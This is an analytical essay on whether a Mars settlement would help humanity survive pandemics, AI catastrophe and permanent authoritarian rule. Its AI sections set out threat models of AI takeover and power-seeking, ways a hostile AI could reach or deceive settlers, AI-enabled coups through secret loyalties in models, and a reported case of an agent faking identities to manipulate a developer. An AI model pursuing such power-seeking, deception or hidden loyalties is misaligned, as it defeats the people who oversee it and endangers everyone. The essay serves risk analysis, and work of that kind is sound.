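The failures described so far depend on bad luck, but an attacker could infect a settlement deliberately, for example by sending a carrier or a contaminated package to Mars before releasing anything on Earth. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad finds it hard to imagine scientists who could kill everyone on Earth with a pathogen but could not get it to another planet in the solar system.

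This is a strong point about people who want to kill everyone, but an engineered pandemic could also start with a laboratory accident. A reader of Thorstad's argument replied that such accidents probably make up a good part of Ord's estimate, and that a settlement would probably remove that part of the risk. The reader admitted to guessing about its size. Whatever the size, accidents differ from attacks because nobody would be trying to spread the virus to Mars.

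For their first calculation, Millett and Snyder-Beattie used a report on laboratory research that judged deliberate misuse to be about as serious a pandemic risk as accidents. But attacks probably account for more than half of the risk of a pandemic that kills everyone, because an attacker can try to design a pathogen that defeats quarantines and medicines, while an accident releases whatever was in the laboratory.

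Whether an attacker would target a settlement also depends on their aims. A government that used a biological weapon in a war would have little reason to infect a settlement unless its enemies lived there. Millett and Snyder-Beattie quote the Gaia Liberation Front, which wanted human extinction for the sake of Earth's biosphere. Such a group might or might not want to kill people on a lifeless planet. Someone with Aum Shinrikyo's ambitions would, and could try to place a follower among the passengers. Ships leave only every 26 months, so the attacker might have to prepare in secret for years.

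### If nobody could return

Mirror bacteria would create a different problem. The building blocks of proteins come in two mirror-image forms, left-handed and right-handed, and living things make their proteins almost entirely from the left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, and in December 2024 a group of 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should unless strong evidence emerges that it would be safe.

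Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect mirror bacteria, whose molecules are reversed. The viruses and other microbes that control ordinary bacteria might also fail to control them. Mirror bacteria could then spread through soil and water, infect animals and crops as well as people, and remain after their victims had died.

An ordinary human virus would eventually run out of hosts, so settlers could wait and then return to Earth, which would still have breathable air and abandoned factories. Nick D and Rob S similarly argue that people in sealed refuges on Earth could go out after a pandemic and recover machines and perhaps food, if they sterilised them. A settlement that could last 50 years but could not make its own computer chips might survive this way.

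If the pathogen stayed in the environment, however, a landing party could catch it and carry it home. The settlement would then have to stay fully self-sufficient while the danger lasted. The survival share already assumes full self-sufficiency, so mirror bacteria would not lower it by making return impossible. But they would make a nearly self-sufficient settlement worthless as insurance. Bunkers and islands would also offer less protection against mirror bacteria than against any other biological danger.

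### What direct work could achieve

Work on pandemics can stop them before the settlement has to survive them. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimate what one broad programme would achieve, using the formula

cost per life-year saved = C ÷ (N × L × R).

C is the cost, N is the expected number of catastrophes in a century, L is the number of life-years lost in each, and R is the fraction of the risk that the programme removes. They set C at $250 billion, roughly the price of bringing the world's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards and keeping them there for a century. They assume that this spending would prevent 20% of ordinary biological attacks but only 1% of extinctions, because the designer of an extinction weapon would try to defeat medicine. To calculate L for an extinction, they assume that Earth would otherwise have had a population of 10 billion for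 another 1.6 million years, which gives about 10¹⁶ life-years.

With the 2% risk from the Oxford survey, the programme would save a life-year for $250 billion ÷ (0.02 × 10¹⁶ × 0.01), or about 12 cents. At the lowest of their own estimates of the risk, each life-year would cost $1,600. Greaves and Tarsney find the argument convincing and agree that, on most of these estimates, the programme would be more cost-effective than bednets and cash transfers even if preventing extinction were its only benefit.

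The 12 cents, however, depends on the assumption that the programme would remove 1% of the risk. If it removed only 0.01%, the figure would be about $12. The value of future lives cancels out in a comparison with settlement, so the useful figure there is $250 billion for a 1% cut in the risk. At a survival share of 50%, spending $250 billion on settlement would have to raise the chance of having a settlement ready by two percentage points to do as well.

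Millett and Snyder-Beattie also discount future benefits by 5% a year, which gives distant generations little weight. On the survey's estimates, saving a life-year then costs between $1,300 and $52,000, which rich countries often pay for health care. On the pair's own two calculations, it costs between $190,000 and $16 million, which is too much by that standard. They calculate that the programme remains worthwhile if the yearly risk exceeds 1 in 10,000. Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 per century, or about 3 in 10,000 per year, is above that threshold, but the superforecasters' estimate is far below it.

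A programme for the world's health systems is probably not the cheapest way to prevent extinction. The Biological Weapons Convention's small staff, for example, cost less than $1 million in 2017, compared with about $77 million for the equivalent organisation for chemical weapons.

Some newer measures aim more directly at the worst cases. Companies that make DNA to order can check the sequence and the customer before they deliver. Laboratories can look for unfamiliar genetic material in sewage or patients' samples to find a pathogen before anyone knows what to test for. Earlier detection would also help a settlement, because fewer ships would leave before the outbreak was discovered. Good masks for essential workers would keep power and food supplies going. Ventilation, air filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light can make indoor air safer even when no one has identified the pathogen, though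 they would do less against diseases that spread by other routes.

### Whether AI raises the risk

AI could make attacks more likely by giving more people the necessary skills. At the end of 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* found that studies of this danger were at an early stage and often speculative. On the available evidence, the language models and biological design tools of the time posed no immediate risk.

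In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting, a researcher at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, saw "a pretty stark qualitative difference" between receiving a complete answer from a chatbot and having to search for the pieces. He disagreed with sceptics who had argued that chatbots could give an attacker little information that a search engine could not.

A randomised trial in mid-2025 tested whether this difference matters in laboratory work. About 150 novices attempted a series of biology tasks, some with chatbots and the internet and others with the internet alone. Few people in either group completed the core tasks, and the chatbots made no significant difference to how many did, although chatbot users did somewhat better on most individual tasks. The trial is evidence that the models of that time did not help novices greatly, but so few people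 succeeded that it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also did not test trained biologists, who might gain more.

Companies have released much stronger models since then, so the result offers little reassurance about 2026. AI could raise or lower the survival share. Lone attackers would find it hard to get anything onto a ship to Mars, but skilled ones might use AI to design a disease that stays hidden for longer.

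### A range for the survival share

There are no direct data on how often a settlement would survive, but a few explicit guesses can narrow the range. The first case is a release that nobody aims at the settlement. If doctors discover fast infections within three months, we assume that a ship carries one in 15% of cases and that the infection survives the voyage in a tenth of those, so the settlement fails in 1.5% of cases. We assume that slow infections stay hidden for a year and always survive the voyage, so the settlement fails in 50% of cases. If slow infections make up 10% to 40% of the pandemics that could kill everyone on Earth, the settlement escapes roughly 80% to 95% of them.

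Even if Thorstad is completely right about attacks, and anyone who tries to infect the settlement succeeds, we would still have to guess how often attackers would try and what share of engineered pandemics would start by accident.

| Input | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Escapes a release not aimed at it | 80% | 95% |
| Attacks that also target the settlement | 50% | 20% |
| Escapes an attack | 40% | 76% |
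| Extinction-level pandemics that start by accident | 20% | 50% |
| **Survival share** | **48%** | **86%** |

A reasonable range is therefore 50% to 85% for a self-sufficient settlement on Mars with rare ships and people willing to close the port. The guess about attackers' aims matters most. If every attack also targeted the settlement, only accidents would leave survivors, and the share would fall to between 16% and 48%. That seems too pessimistic, because it would mean that every government and extremist group wanted to kill people on both planets. But even 85% is far from the near-certain protection that Nick D and Rob S describe. It would cut the risk of extinction by a factor of about seven, not by the "many orders of magnitude" that Millett and Snyder-Beattie think space colonisation might eventually achieve.

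## Whether a settlement would escape an AI catastrophe

A pathogen needs people or cargo to carry it, so a six-month voyage can stop it. An AI system could transmit itself to Mars by radio or build an uncrewed spacecraft to get there. Ord therefore puts unaligned AI among the risks that are almost completely correlated between planets. Whether he is right depends mostly on what such a system would do once it controlled Earth.

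### How people could lose control

*How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, 2026) describes how 80,000 Hours thinks an AI catastrophe could happen. Once AI systems can do most mental work more cheaply than people, companies and governments will have reason to use them in laboratories, factories and offices. Estimates of how many copies of an AI engineer could run at once range from thousands to hundreds of millions. Some copies would work on improving AI, and each improvement could speed up the next. If these systems had goals their makers did not intend, they would already be running much of what they needed to take control of everything else. Humans might go extinct, or survive without any say over their future.

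The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe into six claims about the years up to 2070. The first two are that it will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that act on their own plans, and that people will have strong incentives to do so. The third is that systems with the right goals will be much harder to build than systems that only look good enough to use. The last three are that some of the faulty systems will seek power over people, that this will continue until humanity has no power left, and that this outcome would be an existential catastrophe.

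The third and fourth claims rest on instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek power because it helps with almost any goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power is useful but denies that this is enough to make the argument work. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument's defenders have to show that a wide range of AI systems would care so little about anything else that they would permanently disempower humanity.

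Much of the usual evidence that AI systems can pursue the wrong goals comes from very simple systems. One was trained to open chests with keys, but it collected keys and ignored the chests. Another was rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and learned to put a bucket over its head. Thorstad thinks language models are much less likely to make such mistakes, because they understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o whether, if it were a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons. He also argues that theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues, meant to show that most goals favour keeping options open, are far from enough to predict a catastrophe.

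GPT-4o's answer is weak evidence, because a system can answer a moral question correctly and still behave badly while working on a task. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that an Anthropic agent, during an unusually permissive security test, created fake identities and tried to manipulate a real developer into approving malicious code. But such behavior is far from ruling the world, and Thorstad is right that nobody has given a convincing argument that one would lead to the other.

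His objection concerns how likely a catastrophe is. Like a lower estimate of pandemic risk, it does not favour settlement over direct work. The argument from power-seeking, however, lowers the survival share, which counts against settlement. A system that seeks power without limit is dangerous to everyone on Earth, and for the same reason it is unlikely to confine itself to Earth.

### Whether distance would help

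*Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023) describes how Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, raised this problem with Elon Musk in 2012 while visiting Musk's rocket factory. Musk said that people on Mars might preserve human consciousness if Earth suffered a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation. Hassabis told him to add AI to that list of threats. Musk then invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor its work.

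In a sharper version from The New York Times, which Gizmodo quotes, Hassabis replied that the plan would work so long as superintelligent machines did not follow people to Mars and destroy them there too. Isaacson's account includes the warning about AI but not the remark about machines following people, so the exact words are uncertain.

In 2023 Musk told Isaacson that getting to Mars was "now far more pressing", and that he was also starting an AI company because he needed to make AI safe. By July 2026 he had concluded that superintelligent AI was inevitable. According to Advanced Television's *Musk* (2026), he told The Economist that Mars had only ever been a means of carrying human consciousness into the far future, and that AI was now a very important part of that goal.

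In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad makes Hassabis's point by asking whether a superintelligent machine that controlled all life on Earth would be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists". He allows some chance of this, but thinks it is too small to make humanity much safer.

An AI system that had taken over Earth could attack a settlement on Mars by radio. A signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to arrive, depending on where the planets are, and could carry software that disables the settlement's machines or messages that deceive the settlers. The system could also send a weapon on a probe, which is easier to send than a colony because it needs no air, food or protection from radiation. Missing a launch window would delay the attack by 26 months, but the delay would make little difference if the system already controlled Earth.

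The settlers would also be easy to kill, because an attacker on Mars would only have to break the habitat walls or the machines that supply the air. On Earth it would have to find billions of people who can breathe outdoors.

Distance protects against some weapons. A commenter on *Space settlement and the time of perils* cites an estimate that lasers are effective against targets that can react only up to about one light-second away, which is less than the distance to the Moon. An attacker would probably have to send something that takes months to arrive, and the settlers might see it coming.

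### Settlers who cut contact

Rendall expects some settlers to cut themselves off. They might leave Earth for religious, moral or aesthetic reasons, or explicitly to preserve humanity. If the solar system had ten settlements, he thinks there is a reasonable chance that at least some would stop communicating with the others and enforce the ban. Only a minority would have to survive for humanity to have a long future.

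He admits that some people might break the ban. Twentieth-century totalitarian states could not stop everyone from listening to foreign radio, and a superintelligent system might be extremely good at persuading people to listen.

If each of ten settlements had an independent 10% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escaped would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. But an AI system that has destroyed one settlement can use the same method on the others, so the actual chance is probably much closer to 10%. Ten self-sufficient settlements would also take longer to build than one.

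Another disagreement is about motive. Rendall thinks that an AI system would need "a strange set of motives" to hunt down hermits on other planets. A commenter replied by asking why a hostile AI system would bother to kill the isolated people of North Sentinel Island. If it would kill them to use their land for computing power, it might attack an isolated colony for its resources too. If it would leave them alone, some humans would survive on Earth even without a settlement.

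This reply rules out many, but not all, of the cases in which a settlement would make a difference. An AI system might poison the air while building its factories and kill the islanders as a side effect. Or it might let them live but keep permanent control of Earth. In either case, distant settlers could have a future that nobody on Earth could have.

Rendall argues that an attacker would have to send its forces across a huge distance while the settlers prepared. He adds that most scholars who find it useful to compare attack with defence in war think defence tends to have the advantage. But their evidence comes from human armies. After an AI takeover, the attacker would have the industry of a whole planet and far better scientists, while the defenders might be a few thousand people in sealed buildings.

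Rendall also suggests that settlers could protect themselves with their own superintelligent system. They would then have to make that system safe, a problem people on Earth would have already failed to solve. He further suggests that some groups might give up modern technology. Settlers on Mars could not do that, because they would need machines to breathe, and he concedes that a settlement without modern technology might not detect an attack.

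### Disasters that stop at Earth

The share of AI catastrophes that a settlement would survive depends heavily on how many would involve a system with a reason to leave Earth. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) describes one such system, built to maximise the chance of reaching some goal. It would keep gathering resources, because more resources always raise that chance a little. It might build so many mines and power plants that nothing could live on Earth, which Bostrom calls infrastructure profusion. Mars also has metal and sunlight, so the system would eventually have a use for it.

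An AI system might also attack the settlement before needing any resources from Mars. Settlers who can make their own computers might one day build a rival AI, and they would be easiest to stop while there were few of them. A self-sufficient settlement is more threatening in this respect than a dependent one, which would die anyway when supplies from Earth stopped.

Other catastrophes might spare the settlement. An AI system whose only goal was to keep a set of computers on Earth running might kill people because they could switch those computers off. Settlers who could not reach the computers would be no danger to it, at least for a while. A settlement might also survive if automated weapons and infrastructure failed together, or fought each other, without any system planning to take over. One of Rendall's critics grants that it seems very unlikely that all misaligned systems would try to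 hunt down tiny remnants of humanity.

Even these disasters could reach Mars through shared software. A small colony would be short of workers and would have good reason to let AI run its air supply, farms and workshops. If it used the same systems as Earth, a fault that killed people on Earth might also be present in its machines. The settlers could reduce this risk by keeping older or simpler systems, but those would need much more labour.

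### Which would come first

A settlement can help only once it is ready, and the risk from AI differs in its timing from most other dangers. McAleese separates state risks, such as asteroids, which build up for as long as humanity is exposed to them, from step risks, which come with a single event. He treats the first superintelligent AI as a step risk, because soon after its creation either a catastrophe will have happened or humanity will have a safe system powerful enough to prevent other catastrophes. If he is right, a settlement that became self-sufficient ten years after that event would come too late to protect against most of the danger.

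Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis said in May 2026 that AI leaves humanity with "little margin for error" over the coming decade, according to The Stanford Daily's *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at “species-level transition”* (2026). Elon Musk predicts that AI computing power will exceed the sum of all human intelligence within five years. Axios found that AI companies and investors are organising around the possibility that AI is beginning to improve itself. Lilian Weng, for example, left Thinking Machines Lab, which she co-founded, to lead work on self-improving AI at OpenAI.

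These people make or fund AI, and their statements don't include probabilities. Qureshi is more cautious, calling it "surprisingly plausible (though far from guaranteed)" that AI will compete with humans on almost all mental tasks within a decade. McAleese collected some older forecasts that include probabilities.

| Forecast | Made by | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert survey | 2014 | AI does most human jobs as well as a typical person | 50% by 2040 |
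| Expert survey | 2016 | High-level machine intelligence | 50% by 2066 |
| Metaculus, a forecasting website | 2022 | Artificial general intelligence | 50% by 2041 |
| Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy | 2022 | AI as transformative as the industrial revolution | 50% by 2040 |
| Qureshi, for 80,000 Hours | 2026 | AI competes with humans on almost all mental tasks | plausible by 2036 |

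The forecasts are for different events, so their dates are not exactly comparable. The first four also predate ChatGPT, so they are more useful as the slow end of the range than as a guide to current opinion. Cotra had already moved her date from 2050 to an earlier year.

AI that could take over the world might also arrive well after human-level AI. The experts in the 2014 survey gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow human-level AI within two years, and a 75% chance within thirty. If a self-sufficient settlement is a century or more away, superintelligence would still arrive well before it under most of these forecasts, even with a thirty-year delay.

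### If AI builds the settlement

Advanced AI could make settlement far cheaper. Robots could build the habitats before anyone arrived, and AI systems could design the recycling systems and factories that a colony needs to survive alone. Qureshi reports that some researchers think AI could produce a century of progress in ten years.

If AI speeds up technological progress, work on settlement today would be worth much less than it seems. Suppose a self-sufficient settlement needs 100 years of progress at today's pace, and AI makes progress ten times as fast from 2046. If people start now, they will have made 20 years of that progress by 2046, and the other 80 will take eight years, until 2054. If they wait until 2046 to start, the whole project will take ten years and finish in 2056, only two years later.

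The gain would be larger if AI sped up the work less. If AI only doubled the normal pace, the same two decades of work would bring the settlement forward by ten years. Some steps are also hard to speed up, since launch windows are rare and it takes about twenty years to learn whether children born in the settlement grow up healthy. Research on these steps is more likely to keep its value than a habitat design that AI could quickly improve.

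AI might build a settlement in time if there were a long gap between systems that can do an engineer's work and systems that can take over. In this example, a gap of ten years would be enough if AI did the work at ten times the normal pace. But systems that could speed up engineering on Mars could also speed up AI research, which would tend to shorten the gap.

Work done now on a settlement would matter most if AI progress stalled, or if governments stopped it for several decades. AI could not then take over the work, and the settlement would have time to become self-sufficient. But AI would also pose less risk during the pause, so most of the settlement's value would have to come from protecting against pandemics, war and other dangers.

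McAleese points out that a safe superintelligent system could protect humanity from natural disasters by settling space. On his figures, this benefit doesn't justify building one quickly, because waiting a year adds only about 0.0001 percentage points of natural risk, while a year of research could cut the risk from AI by about one percentage point. Other human-made risks would also continue during the delay, so waiting stops being worthwhile if they add more than a percentage point a year.

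### The direct work

People who want to reduce the risk of losing control of AI can work on it directly. Alignment researchers try to give AI systems the goals their makers intend. Others study how to see what a system is doing internally, since it might hide bad goals, or how to limit the damage if it has them. Outside evaluators test models for dangerous abilities, and policy researchers design rules for companies and agreements between countries. Hassabis supports periodic independent evaluations and wants governments to coordinate more closely on regulating AI within five to ten years.

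The effect of alignment research is hard to estimate. McAleese guessed in 2022 that a superintelligent system built that year would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. At that rate, the problem would take about 50 years to solve. He calls his estimates very uncertain, and he assumes steady progress even though the easiest discoveries may come first.

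If the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI is 10% and a settlement would survive 20% of such catastrophes, a settlement that was ready in time would lower the risk of existential catastrophe by two percentage points. If McAleese's guess is right, alignment researchers would achieve the same reduction in two years. If it is too optimistic by a factor of ten, they would need twenty years, which is still less time than most people expect a self-sufficient settlement to take.

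### The survival share and the timing

As with pandemics, the ranges below are built from guesses about their components. The low case for the survival share assumes that nearly every AI catastrophe would be caused by a system with some reason to target other planets. The high case assumes that a quarter of them would be confined to Earth. The share can't plausibly be much higher, because the catastrophe would have to be irreversible for everyone on Earth without reaching a nearby planet.

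| Input | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophes in which AI would go after other planets | 95% | 75% |
| Settlement escapes one of these | 1% | 5% |
| Settlement escapes a disaster that stops at Earth | 30% | 65% |
| **Survival share** | **2%** | **20%** |

The second row leaves some room for Rendall's hermits, and the third allows for shared software and for systems that expand later. The result depends most on the first row. If half of all AI catastrophes stopped at Earth, the high case would rise to 35%. If none did, the share would be between 1% and 5%, which fits Ord's view.

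For the timing, take a fast view with even odds of dangerous AI by 2036 and a slow view with even odds by 2066. The first is bolder than Qureshi's wording, and the second uses the latest date among the forecasts. If the chance is the same every year, the part of the risk that falls before a settlement is ready is

1 − 0.5^(T/m),

where T is the number of years until the settlement is ready and m is the number of years until the odds are even, which is 10 on the fast view and 40 on the slow one.

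| Settlement ready in | Fast view | Slow view | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 97% | 58% | 77% |
| 100 years | 99.9% | 82% | 91% |
| 200 years | almost 100% | 97% | 98% |

In the table, the catastrophe happens as soon as the AI arrives. If it happened 15 years later, the average in the first row would fall from 77% to 68%. A reasonable range is therefore 70% to 98%. That leaves 2% to 30% of the AI risk for a settlement to guard against, and the settlement would escape at most about a fifth of those catastrophes.

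## Whether a settlement would escape lasting authoritarian rule

Authoritarian rule differs from a pandemic or an attack by a hostile AI system because a dictator usually wants people alive to rule over. Everyone on Mars could survive a dictator's conquest of Earth, but the settlement would still fail as insurance if the dictator ruled Mars too. To escape, the settlers would have to stay out of the dictator's reach and keep their own government free.

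### Which kind of authoritarianism is an existential risk

Rankings often conflate three worries about authoritarianism. Undemocratic government is spreading, it can make other catastrophes more likely, and a world regime might one day become impossible to remove.

Authoritarian rule has spread since 2005. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, count 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, based on ratings the V-Dem Institute collects from over 4,200 experts. About 74% of people live in autocracies, up from 50% in 2005. Only 7% live in liberal democracies, where parliaments and courts also keep the government in check, and the United States has dropped out of that group for the first time in over 50 years. Forty-four countries are becoming more autocratic, compared with 12 in 2005.

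The decline looks steeper when countries are weighted by population. Democracy is back to its 1978 level for the average person, but only to its 1995 level for the average country. Re: Russia, a website that analyses the V-Dem data, reports that 3.8 billion of the roughly 6 billion people in autocracies live in electoral autocracies, which hold elections that are not free and fair. It also reports that Staffan Lindberg, V-Dem's founding director, considers today's wave of democratic decline much slower and usually less violent than those of the twentieth century.

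None of this shows that the new autocracies will last. Nord and colleagues find that 70% of autocracies that begin to democratise succeed, although this figure excludes those that never begin.

Autocracy can also make other disasters more likely. In his chapter on totalitarianism in Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Caplan notes that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence of a coming German invasion. Officials in such regimes are afraid to pass on bad news, because a warning can look like disloyalty. But Caplan thinks totalitarian governments are good at tackling dangers they take seriously, since they can direct a whole economy toward one goal, as Stalin did to get nuclear weapons. If a regime's blunders lead to a war or a pandemic, a ranking should not count that catastrophe again under authoritarianism, because the estimates for war and pandemics already include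 it.

A regime is an existential catastrophe in itself only if it rules all of humanity and never ends. Twentieth-century totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians by Caplan's count, but the countries they ruled could recover.

A world government could also do permanent harm without being an existential catastrophe. In an example from Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but lock in controls that made the whole future 5% worse. If a good future is worth 100, the expected value of the future is 99 without this government and 95 with it. Caplan similarly warned in an Econlib post (2008) that people who want a world government to handle global risks could be preparing the way for a worse risk.

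### How past regimes ended

Caplan distinguishes totalitarian governments, which try to remake how people live and think, from ordinary dictatorships. Ordinary dictatorships have often lasted a long time, but the main totalitarian governments did not. Foreign armies destroyed Hitler's after less than thirteen years, though Caplan thinks Hitler would probably have ruled for life if he had started fewer wars.

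Stalin and Mao ruled for life, but their systems softened under their successors. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives, although China remained a dictatorship. The Soviet Union collapsed six years after its leaders chose the reformer Mikhail Gorbachev to run the party. Caplan concludes that succession is the main weakness of such regimes.

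Economic failure played a less direct part than one might expect. Stalin and Mao were very secure while millions of their people starved, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good. But senior officials could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and they lost faith in their own system. A regime can cut off contact with foreigners, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but it then learns nothing from them and falls behind, until its neighbours can overthrow it at little risk.

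A world government would have no neighbours, so it could stagnate for centuries without falling behind anyone, and its officials would have nothing better to compare it with. Caplan therefore sees world government as the most dangerous political development, even if it began as a democracy.

He estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall in that time, and rises to 25% if the number falls to one. He admits that this involves guesswork. The historical record is also short, and he treats the fall of the entire Soviet bloc as basically one observation because the collapses were so closely connected.

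### How AI could make a regime permanent

Caplan doubts that better surveillance alone would make regimes last longer. After Stalin, the Soviet government kept the country in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, and the main threat came from doubters inside the party. A regime would gain more from technology that could detect such doubters or keep one leader alive indefinitely. AI might help detect doubters by reading every official's messages for changes of opinion.

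80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* explains how AI could remove other ways of ending authoritarian rule. Today a ruler needs obedient soldiers and people willing to work. If machines did the fighting and the work, a strike or an uprising would achieve little. A ruler's death might change little either, because AI systems could go on enforcing his wishes. If he controlled the whole world, there would be no foreign rival to overthrow him.

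*AI-enabled coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is part of Forethought's work on how a small group could take power in the first place. Hadshar also wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, so the two works do not independently support each other.

The profile describes three routes to a military coup. Someone could train military AI systems to obey a head of state instead of the law. A country with a large lead in hacking could take over or disable many systems at once. Or a company could build a secret loyalty into its AI systems, which could pass it on to the next generation they help design. Military systems might then inherit the loyalty years after anyone tampered with a model.

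Even without AI, small forces have sometimes overthrown governments. Sixty troops removed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. They succeeded because other forces did not step in. With an automated army, the plotters might not need anyone else's consent.

A group that took over one country would still be far from ruling the world. According to 80,000 Hours, a country or company might gain global control by outgrowing everyone else economically. A country that started with half of the world's output and grew by 30% a year, while the rest grew by 3%, would produce 99% of the total after 20 years. But no country now produces more than a quarter. The leading country would also have to give up some of the gains from trade and stop its technology from spreading abroad.

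### Reasons to doubt that a regime could last forever

No government has been permanent, so nobody can test the claim directly. George Orwell expected technology to strengthen tyranny, but Caplan notes that photocopiers and fax machines helped people behind the Iron Curtain organise resistance. Bostrom had suggested that a country might use a breakthrough in AI to subjugate the others. Caplan disagreed in 2008 because he thought modern communications would prevent the country from keeping the breakthrough to itself for long enough. However, AI that rapidly improves itself could give the leading country a longer head start than he had in mind.

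80,000 Hours was fairly sceptical about this risk in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile it replaced in June 2025. A simplified calculation in the profile put the chance of a stable totalitarian regime below 1%. Such a regime would have to solve serious technical problems and overcome resistance from its own citizens and the rest of the world.

Secret loyalties in AI systems may also be easier to find than to hide. Researchers have trained AI systems to pursue hidden objectives, but 80,000 Hours says these early examples are basic and easy to detect. Tests might improve as fast as concealment does, as long as companies give outside auditors enough access.

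A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* also argues that anyone who used AI to seize power would make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power instead. That takeover would be a loss of control, so it would belong in the estimate of the risk from AI. The possibility of losing power to the AI might also deter some people from attempting a coup.

Finally, a permanent ruler might not be terrible. Forethought says a dictator's world could be anywhere from the worst possible to the best possible, depending on what the dictator wanted. A ruler whom nobody could threaten would have less reason to torture dissidents, and AI might make everyone rich. 80,000 Hours does not find these arguments very convincing, since people who seize power are often cruel or selfish. Still, because permanent rule by a few might turn out well, an existential catastrophe is somewhat less likely than such rule.

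### Could settlers stay free?

The best argument for settlement here comes from Caplan's point about neighbours. By his estimates, the risk is 250 times as high if only one country remains as it is if the number of countries does not fall. If one government ruled all of Earth, a free settlement would still be its neighbour. Some dissidents might escape to it, and officials on Earth would know that people could live differently. The settlement might even help to end the tyranny, whereas it could not reverse an extinction.

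Caplan's figures probably exaggerate this effect, because one small colony is a poor substitute for almost 200 independent countries. A regime that ruled through machines could also ignore officials who lost faith in it. For the same reason, it might see no need to attack a free colony, at least until it wanted Mars's resources or feared that the settlers would build a rival AI.

If the regime came before the settlement, it could forbid launches or allow only loyal people to leave. A settlement that already existed might still belong to a country or company on Earth, even if it no longer needed supplies. Spain governed its American colonies by letters that took months to arrive, so a radio delay of up to 22 minutes to Mars would not prevent rule from Earth. Local police or AI systems could enforce the orders. If the settlers used the same AI systems as Earth, and those systems had been secretly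 built to obey one person or group, a single coup could take control of both planets without sending any ships.

Settlers could also end up with a tyrant of their own. The astrobiologist Charles Cockell, who has written and edited books on liberty beyond Earth, points out that settlers would depend on machines for air. Anyone who controlled the air or water could threaten everyone else, and a dissident could not easily leave. Cockell has suggested designing habitats to make tyranny harder, for example by having many separate oxygen suppliers. Rulers would be vulnerable too, because they would breathe the same air and a single rebel could sabotage it. But the risk of sabotage would give even a decent government a reason to watch people closely.

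80,000 Hours argues that settlers might have no friendlier regime to flee to, and that distant groups would feel less pressure to adopt each other's cooperative norms. The political scientist Daniel Deudney sees the danger of despotism as one reason not to settle space.

Timing is a problem here too. Much of the recent concern is about people using AI to seize power, which could happen at about the same time as AI becomes able to seize power by itself. If a settlement took a century to build, most of that danger would come before it was finished. The settlement would be more likely to be ready in time to protect against a slower route to world government, like the one Caplan describes.

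### Claims in space as a source of power

Settling space could also affect who rules. Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a group that captured a millionth of the Sun's light would have about 2,000 times as much energy as reaches Earth. If one government or company used AI to gain a long lead in spacecraft, it might claim so much of this energy that nobody could compete with it later.

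80,000 Hours is unsure that settling space first would give a lasting advantage. Followers might develop faster probes and overtake the leader, and nobody knows whether a star or a galaxy would be easier to defend than to attack. But Forethought thinks that rival groups might divide space roughly in proportion to their power when settlement begins, and that this division could become permanent. A brief advantage on Earth might then become a lasting one.

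Existing law leaves much of this open. The biggest space powers stayed out of the 1979 Moon Agreement, which would have set fairly demanding rules on natural resources. The United States, Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates have passed their own laws on mining or owning resources in space. More than 40 countries have signed the Artemis Accords, an American-led set of principles, while China and Russia have announced a rival framework for the Moon.

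Forethought suggests a temporary ban on the "settlement or acquisition" of resources beyond Earth. It also suggests that major treaties on space resources should expire unless countries renew them. Both measures would give people more time to decide how to share space before a few groups could take most of it.

The ban covers settlement as well as ownership, so it would delay any protection that a settlement could offer against disasters on Earth. A narrower ban on claiming territory might prevent most of the land grab and still allow a small colony. But the settlers would need to mine ice and metal, so somebody would have to decide how much they could take. Countries might also ignore the ban if they expected their rivals to cheat.

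Governments may find it easier to agree about distant stars than about mining the Moon. 80,000 Hours argues that any one country is less likely than humanity to exist in the far future, so it has less to lose by giving up a claim to distant stars. A country with a 0.5% chance of disappearing each year has an 8% chance of still existing in 500 years.

### Working on the problem directly

Many governments, courts, universities and charities try to keep power in check, but few of them work on the dangers of AI. As of September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only one public round of grants on AI-enabled power concentration, worth $4 million. Another $1 million would have increased that round by a quarter, though some private money was also available.

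Researchers could train AI systems to obey the law and test them for secret loyalties. Companies could improve their security so that insiders can't tamper with models. Governments could protect whistleblowers and share the most capable systems with legislatures and independent auditors, so that no single office has much better AI than everyone else. Some of this work would also help against loss of control, because an audit for hidden goals is useful whether a person put the goal there or it arose by accident.

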